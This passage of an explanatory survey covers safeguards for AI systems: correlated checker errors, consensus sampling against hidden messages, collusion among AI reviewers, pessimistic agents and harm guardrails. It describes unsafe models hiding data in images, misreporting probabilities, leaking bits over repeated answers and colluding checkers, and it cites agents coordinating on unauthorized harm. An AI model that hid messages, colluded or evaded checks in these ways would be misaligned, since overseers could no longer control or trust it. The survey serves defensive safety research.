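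| Rule | Bad let through, independent | Bad let through, correlated | Bad share of approvals, independent | Bad share of approvals, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 5% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 4.2% | 0.08% | 0.48% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 1.6% | 0.0016% | 0.20% |

With correlated checkers, even requiring all three to approve misses the 0.001 threshold by a factor of two, and two-of-three is hardly better than a single checker. Correlation helps only in that the unanimous rule blocks 9% of good deletions instead of 14%. Liu measured the correlation on exam questions, so it could be quite different for reviewing deletions, but a developer who has not measured it has no grounds for using the columns that assume independence.

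### How often is a unanimous panel right?

A cautious designer might accept only unanimous answers and abstain otherwise. Liu tested this with four models from four companies, comparing their finished answers rather than the probabilities they assign to outputs, which consensus sampling uses. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the models were unanimous on 85% of questions, and 99.5% of their unanimous answers were correct. Unanimous answers were correct only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question.

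The difference arises because the models rarely give the same wrong answer to a maths problem but sometimes do in science. There they may share a convention or a rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needs another. All four then give the same wrong answer, and even requiring all of them to agree cannot catch it.

Liu's rates imply that the panel was unanimous on only 26 GPQA questions and wrong on six of them. With so few cases, the true accuracy of its unanimous answers could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 89%. The MMLU-Pro figure is firmer because it is based on about 480 unanimous answers, of which 143 were wrong. Both tests were also very hard for this panel, whose majority answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions and 46% of MMLU-Pro questions. Stronger models would make fewer shared errors in total, but the errors they did make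 might be just as likely to be shared, given Kim and colleagues' findings on accurate models.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 radiology questions to 34 models and also tested four panels of three. On average, all three members of a panel chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. When every model could also read the same passages retrieved from a reference site, average accuracy across the 34 rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, but the panels' rate of shared error rose to 6.5%. The increase in shared error is too small to mean much on 200 questions, but the extra information did not make the panels' errors more independent.

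*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied eight answers sampled from one fairly small model, which is a weaker check than asking eight different models. The eight answers agreed at once on 746 medical exam questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) they were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

They then tried two ways of disrupting the agreement. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 verdicts. Showing it documents retrieved to contradict its answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones across three benchmarks. Most wrong verdicts remained, but if a designer can add only one more check, new evidence looks like a better choice than another vote from the same model.

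### Picking models that differ

The obvious way to apply Littlewood and Miller's advice is to choose models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models by measuring how often two of them accepted the same false claim. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to detect whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, according to their formula, the correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and differences in accuracy between models easily outweighed the drop in correlation. A less accurate reviewer from another company may therefore be no better than a more accurate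 one from the same company.

They also propose a check that needs no answer key. For example, a tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check gives a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

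Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much models differ without relying on company names. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran a compression program on pairs of answers. Two texts with a similar structure compress better together than two unrelated ones. They then corrected for length and character frequency to score how differently any two models write.

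On all ten benchmarks tested, pairs of models whose scores differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answer. The average correlation was modest, at −0.216, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Panels of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. When at least four of the five had to agree, the diverse panels abstained more often and were no more accurate when they answered. The measure can therefore help in choosing a panel, but the gain is about one fewer wrong answer in ten, a much smaller reduction than independent errors would give.

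### Shared goals are a different problem

All these experiments count wrong answers to questions with known right answers. A misaligned model may give a wrong answer even when it could give the right one. Suppose two models share a goal that would lead both to approve a request to copy certain passwords, and that such a request comes up once in a million requests. Wrong answers to exam questions don't advance this goal, so both models answer as accurately as they can, and the measured correlation between their errors could be low. Both would still approve the password request when it came. Adding more random exam questions would not reveal this, because none of them would give the models a chance to advance their goal.

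The opposite is just as possible, since two copies of a well-behaved model share nearly all their mistakes but have no bad goal. A measured error correlation, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about the models' goals.

Systems with a common goal may also cooperate, which Knight and Leveson's programs could not do. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had authorized, and refusals were rare. Their joint failure did not depend on the task being difficult. This single incident involved near-identical agents, so it does not show whether reviewers from other developers would have refused. Avizienis's rules for isolating teams seem worth keeping, so reviewers should have no way to exchange messages with each other or with the agent they are checking.

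### Two people checking one match

Article 14(5) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a passport gate. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are also exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This exemption covers many of the uses where a false match would do the most harm.

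The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the rule does not yet bind anyone.

Separate review is important, but two people who look at the same pair of photographs can still make the same mistake. A face search returns the most similar faces in its database, so the false matches that reach a reviewer tend to be people who look alike. These are the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. Suppose a fifth of false matches are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts half of those and none of the rest. Each reviewer accepts 10% of false matches. The share that both accept is 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

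The Act's preamble lets the person operating the system be one of the two reviewers, and suggests that logging both verifications may be enough. A deployer who wants more from the second reviewer could hide the system's confidence score and the first reviewer's decision from them. Giving the second reviewer different evidence would probably help more. For example, records of where the identified person was when the camera took the picture don't depend on appearance, so they could reveal a mistake even when a lookalike's face would fool both reviewers.

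## Consensus sampling: answering only where several AI models overlap

A second reviewer can catch a fault only if it is detectable in what the reviewer examines, and some faults aren't. A security hole in a long program can look like ordinary code. An image can carry a hidden message in its fine detail, a technique called steganography. Cryptographers have proved that, for some ways of hiding messages, no practical test can distinguish an image with a message from one without.

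*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025, revised 2026) proposes checking an output by comparing how likely several models were to produce it, without looking at the output's content. A generative model builds its output in small pieces and gives every possible next piece a probability, so multiplying the probabilities of the chosen pieces gives the probability of the whole output. A model that hides a card number in a picture of a horse has to give the few pictures that encode that number a far higher probability than an ordinary model would. People can't check each other this way because, as Adam Kalai explains in a 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, someone who draws a cat can't state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat.

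Consensus sampling extends a method for copyright protection. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data between models and produced only what the models agreed on, so the output was unlikely to reproduce a work that only one model had trained on.

### Drawing, comparing and abstaining

Whoever runs the system has k models and chooses two numbers. One is s, how many of the models it assumes are safe, though it need not know which. The other is R, the number of attempts allowed. In each round, the algorithm:

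1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it
2. computes the probability that each of the k models gives that output
3. returns the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, it abstains.

Suppose a company asks three models for a script to tidy its shared drive. Scripts a and b are harmless, but script u has a hidden flaw that will destroy the signed contract. Two of the models are safe, and the third always writes u. With s = 2, the numbers are as follows.

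| Script | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 67% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0% |

The algorithm never returns u, whereas picking a model at random and using its script would return u a third of the time.

The chance of drawing a script is the average of all three probabilities. Multiplying it by the acceptance ratio leaves the average of the two smallest. Adding up that column gives the chance that a round ends in an answer, which Kalai and colleagues call Z. Here Z = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.45, and the chance of abstaining is

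(1 − Z)^R.

That is 55% with one round, about 17% with three and 5% with five.

The third model can't make the algorithm output its script, but it can cause abstentions. If it were a good model with probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, Z would be 0.95, and the algorithm would abstain after three rounds about once in 8,000 requests instead of once in six.

### The guarantee and what it costs

Call the probability that a model produces something unsafe its risk. The theorem states that

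**risk of the algorithm ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.**

The proof starts with a single round, in which the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it. This average can't exceed the average over any group of s models, including the s safest. Summed over all unsafe outputs, the risk in one round is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models. An unsafe output could be returned in any of the R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average.

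If each safe model in the example had a one-in-a-million chance of writing u, the chance of returning u within three rounds would be at most three in a million, whatever the third model did. The inequality holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

Because the guarantee allows a multiple of the underlying risk, it is useful only when that risk is tiny. Kalai suggests that current models might have a 5% chance of falling for a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round their training, and multiplying that by ten would make the guarantee useless. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once. The method works better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models.

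Raising R makes abstention rarer and the guarantee weaker, but it does not make an individual answer more dangerous, because every round accepts outputs in the same proportions. When the algorithm answers, the risk is at most 1/Z times the average risk of the safest s models. If Z were only 0.0007 and each safe model had a one-in-a-million risk, the limit for an answer would be about 0.14%, which is above the action threshold of 0.001 (0.1%) for clearing out the shared drive when nothing is urgent. But with R = 3, the algorithm would abstain on 99.8% of such requests and keep the risk per request at or below three in a million. R therefore works like the fixed limits that some designers add to an expected-value rule, and the limit it sets holds even when nobody knows how much the models overlap on a given request.

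Kalai and colleagues also prove that any method with the same worst-case risk as consensus sampling abstains at least as often.

All of this assumes that the reported probabilities are accurate. Suppose the third model always outputs u but reports the same one-in-a-million probability for it as the safe models. The three probabilities are then equal, so the acceptance ratio is 1 and the algorithm returns u whenever u is drawn. So the company, or someone it trusts, has to run the models and compute the probabilities outside the models' control.

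### Testing it on hidden messages

The first experiment used strings of 64 random bits instead of a language model. One safe source set each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other set each bit to 1 with 52% probability, and an unsafe source fixed between one and 16 bits to encode a secret. A one-bit secret is impossible to suppress because a safe source produces it by chance half the time. A 16-bit secret appears by chance in only about one in 65,000 strings, so even with R = 5 the theorem limits its probability to roughly one in 10,000, compared with a third for plain mixing. In 20,000 trials per setting, longer secrets appeared in the output less often and larger values of R reduced abstention, as the theory predicts.

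The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of its images. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals, and the abstention rate that the formula predicts. Since the two ordinary sources are identical and the third gives their images zero probability, Z is 0.5.

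| Method | Abstained | Predicted abstention | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 0% (0–12%) | 0% | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 50% | 0% (0–12%) |
| R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 25% | 0% (0–12%) |
| R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 12.5% | 0% (0–12%) |
| R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 6.25% | 0% (0–12%) |

The rate of one third for plain mixing follows from the experiment's design, since one source in three is unsafe. The zeros come from only 30 prompts, so on their own they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%, and the theorem is much better evidence than the experiment.

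The adversary was also deliberately simple. For each prompt and key, it gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero, making it about as conspicuous as possible. Kalai and colleagues present the test as a check that the mechanism behaves as predicted, and it did. But because the safe sources were two copies of one model, the test avoided the main practical difficulty, which is getting different models to overlap.

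### Long answers and long tasks

In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, language models had very little overlap even when their training methods were identical. A rough calculation shows that overlap shrinks as answers get longer. Suppose each word of an answer is a choice between two synonyms, and two safe models pick the first with probabilities of 60% and 50%, independently for each word. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 0.9 for one word, about 0.3 for a hundred and about 0.0014 for a thousand. With a hostile third model, Z is half the overlap, so a thousand-word answer would need about a thousand rounds to have an even chance of being accepted. The guarantee would then allow a thousand times the safe models' risk.

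Real models may do better than this, because a text that starts with one convention tends to keep to it. Short answers from a fixed list avoid most of the problem. Three models choosing whether to delete, archive, ask or do nothing can overlap a lot, even if they would never write the same script. Kalai and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, letting a small, trusted model write the answer while larger models supply short hints or reject bad drafts.

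*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of the algorithm that always answers. In the paper's simulations, the original algorithm abstained about 72% of the time, and 83% when the unsafe models colluded. After R rejections, the new version takes the few rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one that the least cautious models favoured most. This adds a term to the risk, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where Z is the chance that an output is accepted on each attempt and ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The added term is small only if R is large compared with 1/Z.

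In the three-script example with R = 3, the fallback rule would return u about 11% of the time, because u is often among the rejected scripts and the third model gives it a probability of one. Turning two thirds of the abstentions into the worst possible answer is a bad exchange for a system that might be misaligned. In the simulations, the new method has a "safe rate" of 83% and the old one 20%, but that measure counts every abstention as a failure. It also judges an answer by which model it came from, even though an unsafe model can give a harmless answer.

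The guarantee also depends on s being right. If two of the three models always wrote u and the company still set s = 2, the average of the two smallest probabilities for u would be 0.5. Over three rounds, the system would return u 87.5% of the time and never return a harmless script. Setting s = 1 would prevent this, but a single hostile model could then make the system abstain on everything. The proof that abstention stays limited requires more than half of the models to be safe and to overlap. The method does not determine how many models are safe, and models that share a flaw from training may all be unsafe.

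Even when s is right, small leaks can add up over repeated calls. The unsafe models can influence an answer only by choosing among R samples that the safe models could have produced, or by forcing an abstention. These R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3 the limit is two bits, so in the worst case the 67-bit card number could leak over 34 answers.

Kalai and colleagues leave sequences of actions for future work. If the algorithm abstains on 17% of steps, only about 16% of ten-step jobs will finish without an abstention. Some of the rest will stop where stopping does harm, for example after the agent has cancelled a traveller's flight. Steps can also cause harm together even when no single output counts as unsafe. For example, one step might move a contract to a temporary folder, and a later step might delete it by emptying all temporary folders. Other designs for agents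 that act over time instead use agreement among a single agent's hypotheses.

### When voters adapt to the rule

The theorem covers anything the unsafe models might do, but it assumes that the safe models stay as safe in a group as they were alone. Research on juries gives a reason to check this assumption, because well-meaning voters may become less cautious when they know that everyone else has to agree too.

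*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who all want the right verdict. Suppose each of twelve jurors privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time, and conviction needs all twelve votes. If one juror's evidence points to innocence, that juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven vote to convict, since otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If those eleven are voting on their own evidence, then whenever this juror's vote matters, eleven pieces point to guilt and one to innocence. The odds of guilt are then 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict.

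If everyone reasons like this, the other votes carry less information and the argument weakens. The jury settles at the point where a juror with evidence of innocence is indifferent between the two votes, and in this example that juror votes to convict 81% of the time. The table gives the share of innocent defendants such a jury convicts, assuming that half of all defendants are guilty and that jurors think both kinds of mistake equally bad.

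| Jury size | Unanimity, jurors follow own evidence | Unanimity, jurors adapt to the rule | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0.0000004% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

When jurors adapt under a unanimity rule, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises toward 16% as the jury grows. These juries also acquit about 37% of guilty defendants at every size in the table.

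Much of this happens because the jurors think acquitting a guilty person is as bad as convicting an innocent one. By that standard the unanimity rule acquits too often, so they vote to convict. If they convicted only when at least 99.9% sure, the same calculation for twelve jurors would give a wrongful conviction rate of about 0.002%, though they would acquit 86% of the guilty. A designer who requires unanimity because a wrongful action is very harmful therefore needs checkers who weigh the harms the same way.

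Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three and six. They varied the voting rule and whether members could deliberate first. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The model in the table gives the same ordering for groups of three but the opposite for groups of six.

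Guarnaschelli and colleagues used a model to explain the results for groups that did not deliberate. In the model, people sometimes make mistakes, and they do so more often when a mistake lowers their payoff less. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so these errors protect innocent defendants but also let more guilty ones go free.

Other economists have defended unanimity on theoretical grounds. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* considers juries that can talk before voting, or whose failure to agree leads to a mistrial. If a lone holdout causes a retrial instead of an acquittal, the holdout has less reason to ignore their own evidence.

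Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, argue that the trouble with unanimity comes from evidence that is never decisive. If jurors sometimes see arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence, large juries reach the right verdict under unanimity even when they vote strategically. They also report that the bad outcome for unanimity depends on unstable equilibria, which are voting patterns that small changes would upset. The evidence condition is useful for designing safeguards. A checker that sees only a risk score of 0.3 may defer to the other checkers, but it has no reason to defer if it can open the folder and find the signed contract.

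It isn't clear that language models adapt to a voting rule in this way. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had models act out the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*, where one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The verdict had to be unanimous, and the most common result was a hung jury. Every run had a recognisable dissenter, but the other jurors did not change sides in response to him, and only one model, Llama-4-Scout, reached a verdict. This suggests that a unanimity rule for AI checkers would produce stalemate more often than false agreement. But the role-play was about persuasion and did not test whether a checker lowers its standards because others must also approve.

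Training could lower a checker's threshold for approving actions. If a developer rewards three checkers for the group's accuracy, each may learn to approve doubtful deletions and rely on the other two to block them. The developer can remove that incentive by scoring each checker on its own decisions and not telling it how many others will vote.

### Would AI checkers collude?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors want the right verdict, whereas misaligned AI systems checking each other might collude to give the same wrong answer. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems that answer questions "can readily be avoided", even if the individual systems are smarter than people and none of them is trustworthy. He is replying to the common objection that powerful AI systems will inevitably collude if they are used to check each other.

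Drexler lists conditions that help collusion: the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's moves, and all know this, and some can collude successfully without the rest. A designer can reverse each condition. Many systems with different histories can take opposing roles, such as proposing a plan and looking for faults in it. They can exchange only the messages the task needs, answer each question without memory of earlier ones, and know little about their wider situation. If one honest critic can expose a bad plan, collusion succeeds only if every critic joins. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, because competing proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

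This is a good argument against inevitability but weaker support for "readily", partly because developers have often made the opposite design choices. Many agents run on copies of a few models, keep memories and work together on long tasks. Drexler wrote his conditions for systems that answer separate questions, whereas an agent halfway through moving a database is making a series of connected choices.

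Limiting communication is also hard, because allowing only task-related messages does not stop two systems from exchanging plans if nobody can tell an ordinary message from one with a secret inside. Consensus sampling could support Drexler's design here. If several models jointly produced each message with R = 3, an unsafe minority could add at most two bits of hidden information to it. That would slow a conspiracy down, but long exchanges would still leak information.

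Systems with the same goal, like the two models that would both approve the password request, may not need to communicate to act together, so cutting every channel between them may not help. Drexler proposes using diverse systems, but developers can't yet measure whether two models have different goals.

The agreement rule determines how many checkers must collude to get a deletion through. If any one of three checkers can block it, all three must collude, but if two approvals are enough, two colluders can approve it. Requiring all three approvals protects better against collusion but lets a single hostile checker block every deletion, much as an unsafe model in consensus sampling can force abstentions.

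## Acting on the most cautious plausible prediction: the pessimistic agent and the harm guardrail

Consensus sampling compares several models and evaluates one output at a time. A single agent can apply a similar rule to its own hypotheses throughout a long task. The agent on the shared drive may conclude that the folder named "old" is probably junk, but other explanations also fit its observations. A cautious agent would choose an action whose outcome is acceptable under every explanation it still considers plausible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent mathematically and proves several results about its behavior.

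### Planning for the worst plausible world

A world-model is a hypothesis that predicts what will follow from each action. A Bayesian agent first gives each world-model a weight, its prior probability. After every observation, the agent multiplies each world-model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one world-model assigned the observation a probability of 80% and another assigned it 20%, the first model's weight quadruples relative to the second's.

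Most Bayesian agents choose the action with the highest average reward across all their world-models. The pessimistic agent works differently. At each step, it:

1. ranks its world-models by their current weight
2. keeps the likeliest ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses
3. finds, for every possible plan, the lowest expected reward that any of the kept world-models predicts
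4. follows the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.

The table shows how this might work for the folder, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Weight | Reward for deleting | Reward for archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the folder is junk | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A few old drafts are still useful | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The folder holds the only signed contract | 0.04 | 0 | 0.70 |
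| All rewards stop today, whatever the agent does | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

On average, deleting earns 0.93 and archiving 0.79, so an ordinary agent deletes the folder. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only the top two world-models and also deletes the folder, because the worst case is 0.85 for deleting and 0.80 for archiving. With β = 0.97, it also keeps the world-model with the contract, so it archives the folder. With β = 0.995, it keeps all four, and both actions have a worst case of zero.

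In that last case the agent defers to a mentor, a person or existing program that the designers trust to choose the action for it. The agent needs a mentor because pessimism discourages it from trying anything new, so it might never discover good options by itself. It therefore also defers when the mentor might do much better. To check this, it randomly picks one world-model and one hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were true. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a randomly drawn margin.

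Many earlier designs relied on a human to watch the agent and step in before it did something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to one. In their design, the mentor only has to act well, and the agent's pessimism protects against disaster.

### Leaving unprecedented events to the mentor

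Suppose nobody has ever deleted a signed contract from the drive. Call that event E. Cohen and Hutter prove that, over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

**1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).**

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its prior weight. The product c_E w(μ) is the prior weight of a rival world-model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

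The proof relies on the two world-models giving every observation the same probability until E happens, which keeps the ratio of their weights at c_E. The world-models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so if the rival's weight is higher than that, the agent must have kept it. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a worst case of zero. The agent will therefore do something else if any other plan has a worst case above zero, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

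Misleading observations could still reduce the rival's weight until the agent drops it. This is unlikely, because the probability that the true world-model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, and the rival's weight changes by the same factor. If the rival starts at 0.01 and β is 0.9995, the agent might drop it only if its weight fell to 0.0005, a twentieth of its starting value. The chance of that is at most 5%, so the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. With β = 0.999 that figure is 90%, and with β = 0.99 there is no guarantee. If the rival started at one in a million, a 95% guarantee would need β = 0.99999995.

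The 95% applies jointly to every event whose rival starts with a weight of 0.01 or more, because the protection for each event fails only if the true world-model's weight falls too far. Nobody has to list these events or describe them to the agent, but the agent's world-models must include the rivals. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a computer can run within a chosen limit on time and memory, and by restricting the theorem to events that a computer can detect within a related limit. They also suggest raising the starting weights by letting the mentor act alone for a while and then using the updated weights as the new prior.

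Precedent can be a poor guide to harm. Restoring the order system from a backup for the first time is as unprecedented as losing the contract, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the restore to the mentor too. Once an employee has deleted a signed contract without disaster, deleting one has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it. The theorem would still cover narrower events, such as deleting this particular contract, but their rivals probably start with less weight because they take longer to describe.

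### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter show that, despite its caution, the agent earns at least as much reward in the long run as its mentor would. The probability that it asks for help also falls towards zero. Both results hold only in the limit, so a company that installed the agent would know that its questions would eventually become rare, but not how soon. Cohen and Hutter explain that a general bound on the agent's total losses is impossible because some environments contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can repair.

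They also found a counterexample to the idea that a very pessimistic agent would end up behaving just like its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Whatever its level of pessimism, β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer who keeps watching will become 99% sure that the choices no longer come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that sure.

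The observer is certain to become sure eventually, and that will be an unprecedented event. The theorem allows this because it only limits who takes the last step. If β is high enough, the agent will probably lean towards heads until one more head would convince the observer, and the mentor will then happen to flip it. On the shared drive, the theorem would also allow an agent to move the contract into a temporary folder that a person empties every Friday. A designer who cares whether the contract survives, and not just who deletes it, needs a further safeguard.

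### Blocking another system's actions

The pessimistic agent makes its own plans, whereas *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar mathematics to a guardrail, a separate program that blocks another agent's action if the probability of harm might exceed a limit. This suits a system that may be misaligned, because the agent no longer estimates its own risk.

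The guardrail's hypotheses, called theories, can be pictured as the views of a committee of wise people. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of the probability of harm, a majority that sees no danger can outweigh the one member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the true probability can't be higher. In reality, some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to take seriously.

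For independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from the same source, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts. It then uses the harm estimate of the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the true theory will have the most weight. Any theory with a higher product must then predict a higher probability of harm, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability. The proof does not establish how much data this requires.

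An agent's earlier actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, the guardrail keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true value. For example, if the true theory's prior weight is 0.01, a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.0005. The same reasoning and numbers apply to the pessimistic agent.

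The rules can give very different results. Suppose one theory has a weight of 90% and predicts a 0.01% chance of harm, a second has a weight of 8% and predicts a 1% chance, and a third has a weight of 2% and predicts a 50% chance.

| Rule | Estimated harm | Blocked at a 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1.1% | No |
| Rule for independent data | 50% | Yes |
| Rule for dependent data, α = 0.05 | 1% | No |
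| Rule for dependent data, α = 0.01 | 50% | Yes |

The cautious rule is only cautious if α is small enough. With α = 0.05, it ignores the most alarming theory, so its estimate is slightly lower than the average.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent tends to pull the arms it expects to pay most, and it learns from the results. If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are thus the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

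The experiment compared four guardrails, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. One guardrail used the weighted average, one used the rule for independent data, one used the rule for dependent data, and a "cheating" guardrail used the true probability of an explosion.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carried a 10% risk of death, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 pulls. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 5%, the limit would have to be about 0.2% per pull. The weighted average avoided all deaths at strict limits, but at looser limits the agent died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

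The dependent-data rule rejected few pulls when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. It rejected almost all of them when α was close to 0, so there were few deaths but little reward. Values in between gave results much like the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, was about as restrictive as the dependent-data rule with a low α.

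There are 1,024 possible lists of paying features, and the guardrail starts by giving them equal weight. A 95% guarantee therefore requires α below about 0.00005, far into the range where the agent can do almost nothing. At high values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guarantees, but mainly on fairly safe pulls. When the true chance of an explosion was 50%, it usually underestimated the risk. The rate of overestimation is therefore a poor measure of how well a guardrail protects against the worst actions.

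### Harm compared with abstaining

These guardrails don't account for the harm that may follow from blocking an action. Suppose deleting the server's logs carries a 5% risk of a serious outage, but leaving them carries a 30% risk because the disk is nearly full. A guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the deletion and leaves the company facing the higher risk.

A later design from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, compares the risk of answering with the risk of abstaining. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model, the Predictor, only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it abstains. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds,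 log(p / (1 − p)), and the system abstains if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more compared with abstaining.

The same comparison would allow the agent to delete the logs, since that is less risky than abstaining. It would allow this even if moving the logs to another disk were safer still, because it compares the proposed action only with abstaining. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their measure assumes abstaining is the conservative option, and that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. In those situations, an agent would need a different conservative default action or policy, as a car does when stopping in its lane is dangerous.

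Very different increases in risk can also produce the same change in log-odds. Raising the probability of harm from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does raising it from 0.001% to 0.0015%, but the first increase adds 20,000 times as much expected loss. A designer who uses the basic threshold inequality would want to treat these cases differently, so the log-odds limit can't simply replace that inequality.

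Small increases in the risk of harm can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects were additive, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. The LawZero design therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment, but leaves open how to divide that limit between individual answers.

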